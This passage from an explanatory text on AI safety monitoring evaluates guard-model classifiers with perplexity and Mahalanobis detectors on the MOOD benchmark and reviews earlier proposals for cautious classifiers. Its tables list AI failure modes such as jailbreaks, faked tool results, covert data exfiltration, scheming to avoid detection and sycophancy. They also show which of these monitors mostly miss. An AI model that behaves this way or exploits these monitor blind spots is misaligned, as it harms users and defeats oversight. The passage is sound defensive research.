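- A perplexity detector measures how poorly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the new text, averaged over its tokens.
- A Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's final features lie from those of safe training conversations.
- An instruction-tuned model grades the conversation against written principles, or states how uncertain it is about the grade.

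To combine a guard model with a detector, they add the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_detector(x).

They make λ as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the monitor catches, so no example of a new failure influences the choice. Every monitor has a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters:

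| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | secretly uses a tool, for instance to send out user data | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
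| Insecure code | writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | plans harm in its reasoning while avoiding detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | steers the user into self-damaging actions | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The responses are new in all seven sets, and in the first four the prompts also differ from those in training. The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 31.3% of the new failures. Adding both detectors raised that average by about 8 percentage points, with nearly all of the gain coming from four of the sets. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% without the detectors and 45.7% with them, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. No method reached 20%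 on tool deception or insecure code.

The ensemble caught an average of 29.5% of the new failures, slightly less than a single guard model, because its members' outputs were highly correlated. The instruction-tuned model caught only 13.6% with its grades. It occasionally gave safe conversations very low grades, so keeping false alarms to 1% required a threshold so low that most unsafe conversations were graded above it.

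The two detectors helped with different failures. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it works for flattery, which fills a whole response with unusual words, but not for a false claim about a tool, which may take one sentence. The same dilution affected the linear probe on long prompts. The features of familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised recall by the largest proportion for failures whose features lay far from that line. Other new failures lay close to the line, since a guard model, like the sorting classifier, is not trained to preserve differences that do not help it classify its training data.

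Feng and colleagues repeated the test with other model sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 29.9% on the new failures, slightly above the 28.5% for a guard model about 20 times its size without detectors. The Gemma models did not show this advantage. The smallest reached 27.4% with both detectors, while the 9-billion-parameter guard model reached 31.3% alone. The gain also depends on the threshold. When the monitors could flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the best combination averaged 2.3 points more than the guard model across the new failures and the familiar unsafe conversations.

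### More varied training data

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than the MOOD training set contains, and this variety might itself help them recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues held out each of the seven test sets in turn, added the other six to the training data, and measured recall on the held-out set. The Gemma 2 9B guard model's recall averaged 51.8% without any detector, higher than the detectors had achieved with the original training data.

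Some of this improvement came from similarities between the sets. Training on hidden tool use, for example, raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on one extra set each, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. The model trained on all six sets did much better than these six models combined on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%). On the other five sets it was at most about two points better, and on jailbreaks it was seven points worse.

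Together, the six separate models could wrongly flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, against 1% for the single model, so the comparison may understate the value of variety. But the broadly trained model caught only 1.9% of the insecure code. Broader training therefore enlarges the competence region in some directions but barely changes it in others.

### Earlier proposals for cautious classifiers

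Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, had called for more cautious classifiers years earlier. In their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor and colleagues asked how a classifier could detect when its training data don't determine the label of a new input. They also asked how it could learn "conservative" concepts, which cover typical examples and exclude strange or borderline ones.

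Ambiguity in this sense differs from the overlap between classes around x1 = 2. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If there is now a vase on the worktop, the training data do not show whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. El-Yaniv and Wiener's system abstains in such cases, when rules that fit all the training data disagree, but large networks are too flexible for that approach.

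Turner discussed conservative concepts in two 2018 posts, *Ambiguity Detection* and a longer revision, *Open-Category Classification*. Turner objects that ordinary two-class classifiers divide the whole input space between the classes, and so assign far too much of it to each. The sorting machine, for instance, assigns half the plane to class A, although nearly all class A parts lie within four units of (0, 0).

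Turner proposed adding an "unknown" label and penalising the classifier during training for the share of the input space that it assigns to known classes. The usual penalty on complexity would stop this region from shrinking to small patches around individual training examples. An outlier might be left outside the region, because including it would increase the volume penalty by more than it reduced the classification error. Several similar examples would be enough to extend the region to include them. A comment on the longer post notes that training should add the volume penalty to the classification error rather than multiply the two. With multiplication, a classifier could reduce the volume, and so the product, to zero by labelling everything unknown.

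The volume is hard to measure because the number of possible images is astronomically large. Turner suggested compressing the images with an autoencoder and measuring the volume in the compressed space. This works only if unfamiliar images do not land among familiar ones after compression. Turner acknowledged this condition, and the learned features in earlier sections often violated it. Turner also suggested a first experiment on a very small input space, but neither post reports results.

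Distance detectors test a related idea by accepting only inputs close to the training examples. The MOOD results show that this can modestly help a monitor. Plaut describes a less successful test with CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted the training data equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end.

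Plaut and collaborators then let the agent hand control to a mentor, and compared rules for when it should do so. An ensemble and SVDD, a method that encloses the training data in as small a sphere as possible, did no better than asking for help at random. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low worked better. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, because an agent that has missed the coin plays for longer and is more likely to ask eventually. Plaut suggests that moving one small object is a subtler change than the established detectors usually have to detect.

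### The cost of caution

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis combination flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it reacted far more strongly to a harmless change of language than to a real failure.

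Suppose a service handles a million conversations, including 10,000 of a harmless new kind and 100 failures of new kinds. If the MOOD averages for new failures apply, a guard model catches about 31 of the 100 failures, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raises that to about 38. If the harmless new conversations are like the Swahili ones, adding the distance also sends 9,840 of them to reviewers, or about 1,400 for each additional failure caught. The guard model also raises about 9,900 false alarms on familiar conversations, with or without the distance.

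Developers can reduce the reviewing burden by adding unfamiliar inputs to the detector's training data once reviewers have confirmed they are harmless. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations, the share of harmless Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall over the familiar and new unsafe sets did not change. In the example, if the monitor still caught the same new failures, the extra reviews would fall to 760, or about 110 per additional failure.

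Such corrections sometimes carry over to other inputs. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) added a few examples in one language with little training data to a harm classifier, then tested it on other such languages. With features from a Gemma model, the average F1 (from 0 to 1) on the other languages was 0.908, almost the same as the 0.912 on the added language. With features from a Llama model, the average was 0.628, compared with 0.804 on the added language.

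But once Swahili is familiar to the detector, harmful conversations in Swahili may also stop looking unusual, and the guard model would have to catch them without the detector's help. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so its results do not show how many the system would then miss.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much trouble they cause. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed, because attacks are rare. They also reduced errors by passing prompts with intermediate probe scores, about 8% of the total, to a larger language model. A second model can spare human reviewers some work, but it can't catch attacks that the first one doesn't pass on, such as a long attack that gets a low score from the linear probe because harmless code dilutes it.

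Plaut argues that one person could supervise many systems if each asked for help only when uncertain, but acknowledges that enough systems would still overwhelm the supervisors. Because people may also respond too slowly, Plaut recommends that a system take a safe default action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives. For a monitored language model, that would mean withholding the response, so each false alarm would delay a legitimate user and take up a reviewer's time.
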